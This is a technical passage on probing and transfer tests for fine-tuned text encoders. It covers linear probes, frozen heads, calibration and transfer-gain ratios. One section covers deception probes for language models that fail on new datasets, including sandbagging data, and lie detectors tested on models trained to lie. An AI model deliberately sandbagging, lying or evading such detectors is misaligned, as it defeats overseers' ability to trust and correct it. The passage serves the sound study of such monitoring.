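Emotion contains Twitter messages labelled with feelings such as joy or fear. HANS contains sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shared words to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The map recovered most of the difference between the probe and full fine-tuning on HANS, but less than a quarter of it on Emotion.

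The map beat the probe on all seven datasets, which is surprising if the head is linear. With U as the head's weights, U(Wh) = (UW)h, so the map and head together are just another linear classifier on the pretrained vector. Given the same vectors and enough training data, they can't achieve a lower loss than the best linear probe, so the map's lead must have another explanation.

The probe used only the last layer, while the map's score comes from whichever of the 24 layers worked best. On Banking77, the best layers across the runs were 1, 3 and 4, counting from 0. O'Brien and colleagues describe no validation set for choosing the layer, so they probably chose it by test score, which favours the map. This choice alone is unlikely to explain the map's 15-point lead on HANS, though it could explain part of its five-point lead on TREC-6. A fair comparison would require fitting a probe to every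 layer and using validation data to choose the layer for each method.

The map also gets more information from each training text than the probe does, because it learns to match a whole vector from an encoder that has already learned the task, while the probe learns from a single label. This should matter most when labels are scarce. When the researchers used only 20% of the training data for every step, including fine-tuning, the probe's score on Banking77 fell to 14.1% and the map's to 46.5%. But with a smaller sentence encoder, all-MiniLM-L12-v2, the probe scored higher than the map on three of the seven datasets.

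These results suggest that the pretrained encoder already offered more than previously estimated. The map and head together form a linear classifier, so a score of 96.8% on HANS means that some pretrained layer already had nearly everything a linear head needed for that dataset. On Emotion, the map still scored 25 points below full fine-tuning. No linear map from a single layer's first token, at least when fitted this way, reproduced what the fine-tuned encoder had gained. Other tokens may have contained some of the missing information, as in the word-order experiments of Mosbach and colleagues.

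### A random head that never learns

O'Brien and colleagues also trained image models with the head frozen at its random starting weights, so only the encoder could learn. CLIP's encoder reached 98.4% accuracy on satellite photographs with a frozen random head and 98.3% with a trainable one. On a dataset of textures, it scored 75.9% with the frozen head and 77.4% with the trainable one. Freezing the head lowered accuracy more on a dataset of 196 car models, from 82.7% to 78.6%.

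The method failed for DeiT-tiny, a much smaller encoder, when there were many classes and little training data. With 20% of the training images, DeiT-tiny scored 0.5% on the cars with a frozen random head and 12% with a trainable one. On SUN397, a dataset of scenes, it scored 2.6% and 40.5%. The method may have failed because DeiT-tiny's vectors have only 192 dimensions, so the random directions for hundreds of classes overlap, and the encoder has to learn to separate the classes from few examples.

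A head can therefore work without having learned anything if the encoder can adapt to it, though ordinary training may divide the work between them differently. The random head also shows that swapping parts can give misleading results. On the texture dataset, it scored 3.1% on DeiT-tiny's pretrained features, close to chance, while a new linear probe scored 63.3%. The probe's score shows that the pretrained features were useful, and the random head's low score can't reflect lost knowledge because that head had learned nothing.

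### An old probe after fine-tuning

The same problem arises when researchers train a probe before fine-tuning and apply it afterwards. Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*, and also trained new probes for comparison. They used a separate probe for each of 34 classes of thing that a word can refer to in a sentence. "Apple", for example, is an organisation in a sentence about shares and a food in one about juice.

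Fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging caused the largest changes. In BERT's last layer, the probes scored an F1 of 0.835 before fine-tuning. Without retraining, the same probes scored 0.072 on the fine-tuned encoder, while new probes trained on the fine-tuned vectors scored 0.735. So 0.663 of the 0.763 drop came from a mismatch between the old probes and the fine-tuned vectors, not from forgetting. New probes could not recover the remaining 0.100.

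Fine-tuning on whole-sentence tasks disturbed the old probes less than fine-tuning on tagging did. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because the loss for whole-sentence tasks uses only the first token's vector, whereas the loss for tagging uses every word's vector. After fine-tuning on paraphrases, new probes did slightly better than the original probes had done before fine-tuning. The lower layers changed little on any task.

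They conclude that fine-tuning preserves most of what BERT knew about words in context. Their control makes the loss after fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging look more serious. A probe given only the average of random word vectors for each sentence scored 0.637 on the same data, because the words alone carry much of the information. The pretrained encoder scored 0.198 above that baseline, and the fine-tuned one 0.098 above it. By this rough measure, about half of what BERT added was no longer available to the new probes, though the old probe's near-zero score still greatly overstated the damage.

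### When the head's scores are out of balance

Sometimes a much smaller repair than a new classifier is enough. In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) studied image classifiers that already recognise many classes. They fine-tuned a classifier on a new style of picture, such as sketches, but with examples from only half of its classes. Accuracy rose sharply on those classes but collapsed on the absent ones.

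To find the cause, they first tested the features without the head. They averaged the feature vectors of held-out images in each class, then assigned every test image to the class with the nearest average. For the absent classes in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S, two sets of drawings and sketches, accuracy was 32.5% with the pretrained features and 50.5% with the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning had improved the encoder even for classes it had not seen during fine-tuning.

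They then split the head's probability for an absent class into two factors:

p(class) = p(any absent class) × p(class, given that it is an absent one)

The second factor stayed the same or improved. The first factor caused the failure, because the head almost always gave its highest score to one of the classes in the fine-tuning data. This happened because the gradients described earlier lower the score of every class except the correct one at each training step, and an absent class is never correct. Mai and colleagues found that the head's weights for all the absent classes changed in nearly the same direction, so their scores fell together and mostly kept their order.

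Suppose a sketch belongs to a class that was absent from fine-tuning. That class scores 5, the next best absent class scores 3, and one of the fine-tuning classes scores 6, so the prediction is wrong. Adding 2 to the score of every absent class corrects it. The researchers added such a constant and tried three ways of choosing it. The table gives the average accuracies on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S.

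| Model | Fine-tuning classes | Absent classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 23.5% | 23.8% | 23.6% |
| Fine-tuned | 81.3% | 3.5% | 43.3% |
| Constant from the average score gap in training data | 80.3% | 30.5% | 55.9% |
| Constant from treating some training classes as absent | 60.1% | 54.0% | 57.1% |
| Constant chosen on the test data | 73.6% | 47.6% | 60.8% |

The last row is an upper estimate because its constant was chosen using test data, which nobody could do in practice. But both constants chosen without test data also did far better than the unrepaired head's 3.5%. On a collection of eight other image datasets, however, the constant from the second method lowered overall accuracy from 62.8% to 57.4%.

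Mai and colleagues also fine-tuned the encoder with the pretrained head held fixed. On Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects in several visual styles, nearest-average accuracy on the absent classes was 73.7% with the pretrained features, 75.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 69.5% after fine-tuning with the fixed head. They suggest that a head free to change can absorb the bias against the absent classes, while fixing the head forces that bias into the encoder's features.

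Their setting differs from the usual one in text classification, where the head is new and has no absent classes to forget. They also mainly used plain gradient descent with momentum. Adam, the usual choice for language models, gave similar benefits only when the learning rate was small enough. The general point still applies to text classification, though. A head that appears to have forgotten half its classes can differ by only a single constant from one that recognises many of them.

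### Deception probes on a second dataset

The old classifier may also have learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label only in the first dataset. When the dataset changes and the encoder stays the same, a frozen classifier still relies on whatever feature it learned, whereas training a new head on the same encoder could find a different one.

The safety organisation Apollo Research, for example, trained linear probes to tell honest from deceptive responses by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and reported AUROC values of 0.96 to 0.999. AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, the score used in the seizure study, here on a scale from 0 to 1, where guessing gives 0.5. In 2026, a follow-up evaluation applied the same approach to five smaller models, three Llama and two Gemma. It used three of Apollo's datasets, in which a model plays a role, trades on inside information, or deliberately does badly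 on a test (sandbagging).

The probes worked well on held-out dialogues from the dataset they were trained on, with AUROCs of 0.863, 0.908 and 0.936 for Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They mostly failed on other datasets. The average AUROC over 30 combinations of model, training dataset and test dataset was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing.

The most informative failures came from probes trained on roleplaying, which scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging. Scores this far below 0.5 mean that the probes consistently ranked honest responses as more deceptive. Probes relying on features unrelated to the labels would not produce such a consistent reversal. Reversing the scores would give about 0.73 to 0.84, but knowing to reverse them would require labels from the new dataset. New probes trained on the sandbagging data scored between 0.99 and 1.00, so the hidden states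 contained ample information for separating the two kinds of response.

That information may not concern deception. The roleplaying data consist of free conversation and the sandbagging data of multiple-choice answers. Even on the smallest model, probes separated the sandbagging classes almost perfectly, which suggests that differences in style or format may reveal the label. The 70-billion-parameter model wrote all the responses and the smaller models only processed them, so a probe on a small model could detect signs of deception in the text, but not that model's own intention to deceive.

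The scores within a dataset are uncertain too. The roleplaying data contain only 84 honest dialogues, and a single test split had about 17 of them. The AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 0.97 depending on the random split, so the evaluation switched to averaging over five splits. That uncertainty is too small to explain the reversal, which appeared in all five models.

Training can also change how a model's lies appear in its hidden states. *Did you lie* reports tests of lie detectors on 13 reasoning models that researchers had trained to lie. Detectors did better on more capable models when a prompt called for the lie, but every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse when the lying came from training. Retraining the detectors on the changed models would test whether the hidden states still contain evidence of lying, since a drop like this can occur even if they do.

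### Truth probes and the word "not"

A much smaller change in the dataset can also make a probe fail. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on the hidden states of LLaMA 30b to separate true statements from false ones about subjects such as animals, companies and chemical elements. They tested each probe on a subject left out of its training data. On scientific facts, the probes were right 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the layer, so they seemed to have found a general signal of truth.

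They then negated the sentences, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the new statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%. The probes scored 37% to 41% on the negated facts.

A probe that ignored the word "not" would give each negated sentence the same label as the original, so it would get the negation wrong whenever it got the original right. With 83% accuracy on the original facts, it would score about 17% on their negations. The actual scores lie between 17% and chance, so the probes probably responded in part to whether the sentence paired things that belong together, such as the earth and orbiting the sun. That feature matches truth well in simple positive sentences but badly in negated ones.

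Adding negated sentences about companies to the training data, alongside the original positive facts, raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53–60%. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes probably found a feature that merely correlates with truth in the training data. They add that this problem is hard to avoid. Researchers can train a probe only on statements they can confidently label true or false, and in such data "true" may coincide with "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to check online".

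They also tested a method Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, which needs no truth labels. It trains a probe on pairs of a sentence and its negation to give confident answers whose probabilities add up to one. A probe can meet both requirements just by detecting which sentence contains a negation. In the last layer, the probe gave positive sentences an average probability of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, although about half of each kind were true, and its accuracy was 55%. Training a new probe therefore doesn't guarantee that it finds the intended feature if an easier one also satisfies the training objective.

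In a reply to the work on labelled statements, Yetman accepts the concern but argues that it doesn't make probes useless. A successful probe still shows that the hidden states carry information correlated with truth, even if a different feature produces the correlation. Similarly, cells in the brain's first visual area respond directly to patterns of light on the retina, but later areas use their signals as information about objects. Yetman also argues that one probe's failure is poor evidence that information is absent, because another probe might find it. Only the failure of many different probes would be strong evidence, though not conclusive.

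The two positions are largely compatible. The negation results are good evidence that these probes would make poor lie detectors, since a lie detector has to work on sentences unlike its training data. They don't show that LLaMA's hidden states lack information about the truth of negated sentences. The second set of probes was trained on negations about companies but none about scientific facts, and Levinstein and Herrmann expect that more varied training data would produce better probes. If a probe did better on negated facts, that would show that the information is there, though the probe might be relying on another shortcut.

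### A probe that depended on numbering

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave a network nine numbered sentences and added a random vector to the hidden states of one of them. They then tested whether a linear probe could identify the altered sentence from the hidden state of a later token. Random guessing would be correct 11.1% of the time.

Part of the study used untrained networks with random weights. With a strong disturbance, probes on these networks identified the right sentence 31.5% of the time from the token immediately after the list. Attention had carried a trace of the disturbance forward, even without training. The trace disappeared when the researchers blocked attention from the altered sentence to later tokens.

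They then froze probes of this kind and tested them on new text. On new numbered sentences, accuracy was between 20.6% and 28.9%. Removing the numbering from the same sentences lowered it to between 11.1% and 12.2%, about the level of guessing.

Rubin and colleagues explicitly decline to conclude that the network no longer carried information about the location without numbering. Removing the labels also shortens the input, which changes the position of every later token and its distance from the altered sentence. Any of these changes could leave the trace intact but move it to directions that the frozen probe doesn't use. A new probe trained on unnumbered lists would show whether the location was still linearly usable.

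The same study also compares a trained probe with a model's own answers on identical inputs. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, an open language model, the model's answers about which sentence had changed were at chance, 11.1%, while a linear probe on its hidden states reached 98.3%. By the end of the base model's training, the model's accuracy had risen to 89.6% and the probe's to 99.1%. Most of the improvement in the answers therefore came after the location was already easy to extract. The model's output was a poor measure of what its hidden states contained, much as the fine-tuned heads' output was for RoBERTa's pretrained features.

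## How the test on a second dataset works

A trained head can fail on a new dataset just because it doesn't fit the new vectors. The usual transfer test avoids this problem by training a fresh head on the second dataset, B. It does this for two encoders, one fine-tuned on a first dataset, A, and one only pretrained, and compares how well the two heads perform on B.

### The procedure

Aristimunha, de Camargo and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Structure of Cognitive Tasks with Transfer Learning*, give a clear account of the version with a frozen encoder. They worked with EEG recordings of people doing 11 tasks, such as judging whether two words are related. For text, the steps are:

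1. Fine-tune the encoder and its head together on A's training texts.
2. Discard the head and freeze the encoder.
3. Train a fresh head on B's training texts.
4. Score that head on B's test texts.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the pretrained encoder, using the same texts, pooling rule and kind of head.

The EEG study had no step 5 because its networks started from random weights, so there was no pretrained encoder to compare. This step is essential for a language model because a head on the fine-tuned encoder may do well on B from pretraining alone.

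B's test texts must also be new to the encoder. Aristimunha and colleagues divided the people in their recordings into training, validation and test groups and kept the same groups for every task, so nobody in the test group for one task had contributed training data for another. The equivalent for texts is to check that A contains none of B's test texts or near copies of them.

The two heads need equally good training. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues gave both heads in each comparison the same search over training settings, then chose the best settings for each head separately. *Brain4FMs* (2026), a benchmark of models for brain signals, compared frozen encoders with fully fine-tuned ones, but reused the head's learning rate from full fine-tuning for the frozen encoder. A rate that suits a head training alongside its encoder may not suit a head training alone, so sharing one rate may not train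 both heads equally well.

### Two reference encoders

Two more encoders make the comparison easier to interpret. The first is a copy with random weights, which gives a floor for the scores on B, as it did for the earlier probes. If the pretrained and fine-tuned encoders score no higher than this floor, nothing either of them learned is helping the head, and a tie between them is not evidence about transfer.

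An encoder with random weights can set a surprisingly high floor. *No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) passed pretrained word vectors through networks with random weights and trained only a logistic regression on the output. Over ten language tasks, the best random network averaged 1.7 points below the paper's own version of InferSent, a sentence encoder trained on labelled sentence pairs. On a question-classification task, randomly projecting pooled word vectors from 300 numbers to 4,096 raised accuracy from 81.5% to 88.8%. A fair floor therefore needs vectors of the same size as the trained encoder's.

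A random copy of the encoder meets that condition automatically, but the researcher must decide whether the copy keeps the pretrained token table. If it does, the gap between the random and pretrained encoders shows what pretraining put into the layers. If the table is also random, the gap includes what pretraining put into the table too.

The random copy also prevents mistakes when comparing architectures. On one dataset of imagined movements, Maye-Lasserre and colleagues found that one pretrained EEG encoder outscored another by 0.18 κ, but the difference was already there when both had random weights. Pretraining had improved each encoder's score by only about 0.05.

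The other reference is an encoder fine-tuned on B. It shows how much labels from B can improve the encoder, and so whether the encoder fine-tuned on A had anything to gain. Its original head also has to be replaced, and the fresh head should train on texts from B that the encoder hasn't seen. *Taskonomy* (Zamir, Sax and colleagues, 2018), a large study of image tasks, separated its data in this way. It trained the encoders on 120,000 images, and the small networks on top of the frozen encoders on up to 16,000 other images from different buildings. For a fair comparison, the fresh heads on all four encoders should train on the same texts from B.

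### Transfer gain, available gain and their ratio

Let g₀ be the pretrained encoder, g_A the encoder fine-tuned on A (called g₁ in earlier sections) and g_B the encoder fine-tuned on B. Let s(g, B) be the test score on B of a fresh head trained on the frozen encoder g. The transfer gain T and the available gain C are:

T = s(g_A, B) − s(g₀, B)

C = s(g_B, B) − s(g₀, B)

The ratio T/C is the transfer gain as a share of the gain from fine-tuning on B. If the pretrained encoder scores 70, the one fine-tuned on A scores 76 and the one fine-tuned on B scores 85, then T is 6, C is 15 and T/C is 0.4.

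When C is close to zero, fine-tuning on B adds little to what the pretrained encoder already provides. T will then probably be near zero too, whatever the encoder learned from A, and the ratio becomes unstable. C can even be negative, as with the seizure encoder whose frozen features beat the fully fine-tuned model. In such cases it is better to report T and C without the ratio.

C isn't a strict upper limit on T, because A may have more or better labels than B. One task that Aristimunha and colleagues tested was telling from a recording whether the person had heard a standard or an unusual tone. In one of their networks, frozen features from any of six other tasks gave higher accuracy on this task than training the whole network on it. T/C would be above 1 in such a case. The ratio is negative if C is positive and fine-tuning on A made the features worse for B.

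A ratio of 0.6 on one dataset and 0.4 on another doesn't show that the features transferred better to the first, because equal steps in the ratio may not be equally hard to achieve. Zamir and colleagues warn against rescaling scores linearly to a range from 0 to 1, because the quality of the output can rise at different speeds along that range. They instead counted the percentage of test images on which one network beat another.

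The ratio also depends on which baseline counts as 0. Aristimunha and colleagues set chance to 0 and a network trained on the target task to 1. Griffiths and Musolesi set an encoder with random layers to 0 because they wanted to measure the effect of pretraining. For T/C, the pretrained encoder is 0 because the ratio is meant to measure what fine-tuning on A added.

### What three hypotheses predict

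If a model does well on A, the pretrained encoder may already have had usable features, so that only the head learned from the labels. Fine-tuning may instead have added features to the encoder that serve the task in general. It may also have added features that work only on A, such as one that recognises a phrase common in A's positive reviews. The table shows the results expected under each hypothesis for fresh heads on frozen encoders, provided that B involves the same task and C is well above zero.

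| Hypothesis | Gain on unseen texts from A | Transfer gain on B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained features were enough and only the head learned | About zero | About zero |
| Fine-tuning added features that serve the task in general | Positive | Positive |
| Fine-tuning added features tied to A | Positive | About zero, or negative if useful features were lost |

The gain on A is s₁ − s₀ from the earlier section on probes, the fine-tuned encoder's score minus the pretrained encoder's. Only this column separates the hypothesis about the head from the one about features tied to A. If someone tests only B and finds no gain, both hypotheses remain possible.

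Real encoders can have both general features and features tied to A. A transfer gain of 6 points on B after a gain of 16 on A shows that some of what the encoder learned is useful on B. It doesn't show that 6/16 of the new features are general, because a point on A and a point on B may not represent the same amount of learning.

### A worked example

The following scores are invented. Two models with different pretrained encoders both score 90 on A after fine-tuning. Every score comes from a fresh head on a frozen encoder, tested on texts that neither the encoder nor the head has trained on.

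| Encoder | Model 1 on A | Model 2 on A | Model 1 on B | Model 2 on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | – | – | 55 | 55 |
| Pretrained | 74 | 89 | 70 | 70 |
| Fine-tuned on A | 90 | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| Fine-tuned on B | – | – | 85 | 85 |

The two models have identical results on B: T is 0 and C is 15, so T/C is 0. The pretrained encoder beats the random one by 15 points, so the fresh head benefits from pretraining. Fine-tuning on B shows that there was room for improvement. If the test set is large enough to measure these differences well, the null result is sound for both models.

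Someone who looked only at B might conclude that the signal is in the head, which fits model 2. Its pretrained encoder supports a score of 89 on A, and fine-tuning the encoder added one point. So nearly everything the model learned from A's labels was how to map existing features to those labels, and the encoder gained almost nothing new that could have transferred to B.

The same conclusion is wrong for model 1. A fresh head scores only 74 on A with the pretrained encoder, but 90 with the fine-tuned one. The original head can't account for this 16-point gain because the researcher has discarded it. Model 1's encoder therefore learned a great deal from A, although none of it improved the score on B.

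A ratio with a lower baseline would hide the null result. Measured from the random encoder, the encoder fine-tuned on A achieves (70 − 55)/(85 − 55), or half, of the gain achieved by the encoder fine-tuned on B. Measured from chance, if chance is 50, it achieves 57%. Pretraining accounts for all of the gain from A in both ratios, so it would be a mistake to read either as substantial transfer.

### Why the control on A needs unseen texts

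If the researcher scored the fresh head on the encoder's own training texts, memorisation alone could make an encoder look like model 1. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* measured how much fine-tuning makes training and test data diverge by comparing the distances between groups of examples with different labels in each. On a task of identifying what a preposition does in its sentence, fine-tuning a small BERT reduced the correlation between the two sets of distances from 0.82 to 0.44, and the accuracy of fresh heads on the test data from 86.3% to 85.1%. The correlation also fell on three other tasks, but accuracy on those rose slightly.

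Unseen texts from A still contain A's shortcuts, such as a website's style if most of the positive reviews come from that site. The control therefore shows that the encoder learned something useful for predicting A's labels, but not that what it learned is part of the task. The main purpose of B is to test this on texts without the same shortcuts.

An early study of image networks included a similar control. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues randomly split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. They froze the first few layers of one network, reset the later layers to random weights, and trained those later layers on the other half of the classes. As a control, they also retrained the later layers on the same half that the frozen layers had been trained on.

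When they froze the first four or five layers, accuracy dropped even in the control. The original layers had adapted to each other during joint training, and the new upper layers could not relearn to work with the frozen ones. Without the control, this drop would have looked like evidence that the features were specific to their first dataset. When only the last one or two layers were new, accuracy in the control nearly returned to its original level. Adding a new linear head to a whole encoder resembles this last case, so the problem should be small, but running the control on A would test this.

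### Freezing the encoder or training it further

In another common version of the test, the researcher attaches a new head to the encoder fine-tuned on A, trains both parts on B, and compares the result with that of a pretrained encoder trained the same way. This version measures whether the encoder fine-tuned on A is a better starting point for learning B, while the frozen version measures whether its features are already more usable. Tamkin and colleagues draw the same distinction between transferable parameters and transferable representations.

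The two versions of the test can give different results. Suppose a fresh head trained on B scores 70 with the frozen pretrained encoder and 78 with the frozen encoder fine-tuned on A. If the encoders are then trained on B as well, both models reach 85. The 8-point transfer gain disappears because the pretrained encoder learns the same features from B's labels.

Full fine-tuning can hide large differences between encoders that show up when they are frozen. *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders* compares a modern BERT with CrossBERT, which moves the prediction of missing words into a separate small network. On GLUE, a collection of language tasks, the two averaged 86.4 and 86.6 after full fine-tuning, but 67.4 and 73.8 with linear probes on frozen features. A third encoder, NeoBERT, scored higher than both after fine-tuning, at 88.8, but much lower when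 frozen, at 58.7. These comparisons are between pretrained encoders, but full fine-tuning could hide similar differences when an encoder has already been fine-tuned on A.

Training the copied layers further can also show a benefit that doesn't appear when they are frozen. In the experiment by Yosinski and colleagues, freezing four or more layers copied from a network trained on the other half of ImageNet lowered accuracy. When the copied layers were trained further, accuracy was on average 1.6 points higher than in a network trained only on the target half. Longer training didn't explain this gain, since networks trained equally long on the target half alone did not improve in the same way. The baseline network started from random weights, so the 1.6 points measure the benefit of earlier training, not a gain over a pretrained encoder.

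Further training helps more on some datasets than on others. *Brain4FMs* reports that full fine-tuning beat a frozen encoder by an average of 3.26 AUROC points across 414 combinations of model and dataset. Most combinations improved moderately, and a few improved a great deal.

Mixing the two versions in one comparison makes the result hard to interpret. *GoEmotions* (2020) introduced a dataset of texts with detailed emotion labels, fine-tuned BERT on it and then tested the model on other emotion datasets. In one setup it trained only a new final layer on the target dataset, and in another it trained the whole model further. The baseline was BERT fine-tuned on the target dataset alone.

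Comparing the frozen setup with that baseline gives roughly T − C instead of T. Suppose the frozen encoder fine-tuned on A scores 78, a fresh head on the frozen pretrained encoder scores 70, and the baseline scores 85. The transfer gain is 8 points, but the encoder seems to have transferred badly because it scores 7 points below the baseline. The baseline does match the setup with further training, because both models train fully on the target dataset.

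The head in the frozen setup in *GoEmotions* may also have been undertrained. All the setups used a learning rate of 0.00002 and three passes through the data, which is reasonable for training a whole encoder but very little for a single layer. With 100 training texts in batches of 16, the head gets only 21 steps. Adam changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so 21 steps would change each of the head's weights by about 0.0004 at most.

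### Choosing the second dataset

B can differ from A in its texts, its labels or both. *To Share or not to Share* (2021) separates these changes by describing each dataset by its task and its domain, or kind of text. If A contains film reviews and B contains product reviews, both labelled as positive or negative, only the domain changes. The task changes instead if B has the same film reviews as A but labels them by the film's genre.

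Keeping the task and changing the texts is the most direct way to test whether features serve the task in general. A gain shows that at least some of what the encoder learned doesn't depend on A's subject matter or style. The labels should mean the same thing in both datasets. If A counts three-star reviews as negative and B leaves them out, a poor result may partly reflect the different definitions. A poor result may also occur because the new texts don't activate what the encoder learned. Merchant and colleagues found that fine-tuning can change an encoder's output much less on texts from another domain.

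If both datasets use the same texts with different labels, differences between the texts can't explain a difference in results. Zamir and colleagues did this with images, using about four million indoor images that were each annotated for 26 tasks. The preposition data in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* have one set of labels for a preposition's role and another for its function, which allows a similar comparison for language.

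A null result with new labels is weak evidence about the original task, because features for judging sentiment can be completely general and still useless for predicting genre. A gain can also mislead if the two sets of labels are correlated. If most of the positive reviews in A are about comedies, an encoder fine-tuned on sentiment may help predict genre for that reason alone. Because A and B use the same texts, the researcher also has to keep B's test texts out of the fine-tuning on A.

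When both the texts and the labels change, a gain is impressive, but a null result has more possible causes. Aristimunha and colleagues chose this harder setting to map how different mental tasks relate to each other. A null result is easier to explain when only one thing changes at a time, with one dataset that keeps the task but changes the texts and another that keeps the texts but changes the task.

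The result is specific to the pair of datasets tested. Yosinski and colleagues define the generality of features learned on A as how far they can be used for B, which depends on how similar the two datasets are. In their experiments, features transferred less well between the man-made and natural categories of ImageNet than between random halves of it. For text, finding where the gain disappears would take a series of datasets that are less and less similar to A.

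The result can also depend on which dataset the features are learned from. Aristimunha and colleagues used two EEG tasks, both labeled by whether the person was seeing, hearing or feeling a stimulus. The stimuli were brief in one task and continuous in the other. Features learned from the continuous stimuli transferred fairly well to the brief ones, but transfer in the other direction did not work well. A null result in one direction is therefore no reason to expect one in the other.

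## What fine-tuned encoders have done on second datasets

In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar fine-tuned BERT-base on several tasks and measured how training on each one rearranged the encoder's output for a different task. Their experiment on English prepositions has all the scores needed to calculate the transfer gain T and the available gain C.

### Prepositions: a small, complete case

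The second task, B, was to label a preposition's function with one of 40 labels. A related task labels the preposition's role in the scene the sentence describes. In "she works at a bank", for example, the function of "at" is to mark a place, but its role is to link a person to an employer.

Zhou and Srikumar used DirectProbe, which groups the encoder's vectors into clusters. Each cluster can contain only one label, and the regions the clusters span can't overlap. If there are as many clusters as labels, a linear classifier can separate the labels. If there are more, at least one label occupies several separate regions and the classifier has to be nonlinear. The distance between two clusters is the width of the widest empty band that separates them.

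On the smallest BERT, which has two layers, the method found 3,936 clusters for 17 parts of speech before fine-tuning and 20 afterwards. In BERT-base, most tasks already had one cluster per label, so the labels were separable before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning still pushed them further apart. The gradients described earlier may explain this, because the log loss keeps falling as the classes move apart, even when every prediction is already right. Zhou and Srikumar suggest that wider gaps help on new texts because they leave room for more classifiers that fit the training data.

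If so, fine-tuning on a different task should help B when it widens the gaps between B's labels and hurt when it narrows them. The table gives the accuracy of new two-layer classifiers trained on the frozen last layer. The distance column shows how far, on average, each function moved from its nearest neighbour.

| Encoder fine-tuned on | Gain on that same task | Change in distance between functions | Accuracy on functions |
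|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 87.75% |
| Functions | +1.83 | +5.29 | 89.58% |
| Roles | +6.65 | +1.02 | 88.53% |
| Parts of speech | +2.29 | −1.68 | 83.24% |

C is 1.83 points. Fine-tuning on roles gives a T of 0.78, so T/C is 0.43. Fine-tuning on parts of speech gives a T of −4.51 and a T/C of −2.46. Part-of-speech tagging gives all prepositions the same label, so it pulls together words that have to stay apart for the function task, and all 40 functions moved closer to their nearest neighbour.

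The encoder fine-tuned on roles resembles model 1 in the invented example. New classifiers improved by 6.65 points on roles but by less than one point on functions, so someone who tested only on functions would greatly underestimate what the encoder had learned. The encoder fine-tuned on parts of speech also improved results on its own task but lowered them on B.

The two preposition tasks use the same texts, with 4,282 prepositions for training and 457 for testing. Moving from roles to functions therefore changes only the labels, so the result can't show whether the features work on other kinds of writing. The part-of-speech data come from a different collection, so that comparison changes both the texts and the labels, although the distances suggest that the conflict between labels caused most of the drop in performance.

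The ratio of 0.43 is very uncertain. With 457 test items, 0.78 points is three or four prepositions. Restarting the classifier five times gave standard deviations of 0.41 points on the pretrained encoder and 0.67 on the one fine-tuned on functions, and these figures leave out the variation between fine-tuning runs. The loss of 4.51 points is about 21 prepositions, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

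### Training the encoder again on the second task

Most larger studies train the encoder further on the second dataset, so they test how good a starting point the encoder is. In *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding*, Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large separately on each of 11 first tasks, then fine-tuned copies of each resulting model on each of 10 second tasks. They repeated everything three times and used models that had skipped the first task as a baseline, which averaged 78.2.

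| First task | What the model does | Average change on the second tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos QA | Answers questions about causes and effects in blog posts | +2.6 |
| HellaSwag | Picks the most plausible continuation | +2.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | Answers general-knowledge questions | +1.9 |
| MNLI | Judges whether one sentence follows from another | +0.7 |
| SciTail | The same, for school science | +0.2 |
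| SST-2 | Judges whether a film review is positive | −0.4 |
| QA-SRL | Answers questions about the verbs in a sentence | −1.3 |
| QAMR | Answers questions about any word in a sentence | −1.8 |
| QQP | Judges whether two questions mean the same | −7.1 |
| SocialIQA | Answers questions about social situations | −7.9 |
| CCG | Tags each word with a detailed grammatical category | −9.9 |

Tasks that require inference or everyday reasoning helped most, though SocialIQA is a surprising exception. Cosmos QA produced the largest gain, raising the score on MultiRC, a reading test, by 10.1 points from a baseline of 47.4. CommonsenseQA produced the second largest, raising the score on COPA, a test about causes and effects, by 8.7 points from 86.0. Scores on CommitmentBank, a small inference dataset, could not improve because the baseline accuracy was already 100%.

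Some of the changes in score come from training runs that failed completely. One of the study's 25 diagnostic tasks was to label who did what to whom. The baseline averaged 61.9 on this task, and six of the 11 first tasks each seemed to add about 31 points, most likely because two of the three baseline runs scored about 93 and the third about zero. Pruksachatkun and colleagues report failed runs on this task and kept them in the averages. They also found that training first on QQP or SocialIQA made failures more common. A first task that makes training more reliable is useful, but the higher average may not come from new features.

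CommonsenseQA and Cosmos QA each served as both a first and a second task. Training twice on the same dataset, with the optimiser reset in between, gave a lower score than training once, by 1.6 points for CommonsenseQA and 0.4 for Cosmos QA. These encoders had already trained on the second dataset's task, so an encoder can have learned that task and still show no gain in this version of the test.

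To find out which skills mattered, the researchers fine-tuned every model on the diagnostic tasks and correlated those scores with scores on the second tasks. Among the tests of whole sentences, three had notably strong correlations. Each asks the model to detect whether someone has altered a sentence, by swapping neighbouring words, replacing a word or exchanging two clauses. These are the diagnostic tasks most like RoBERTa's pretraining, in which it predicts hidden words. For two of the three, the correlation came almost entirely from differences in how much harm the first task did.

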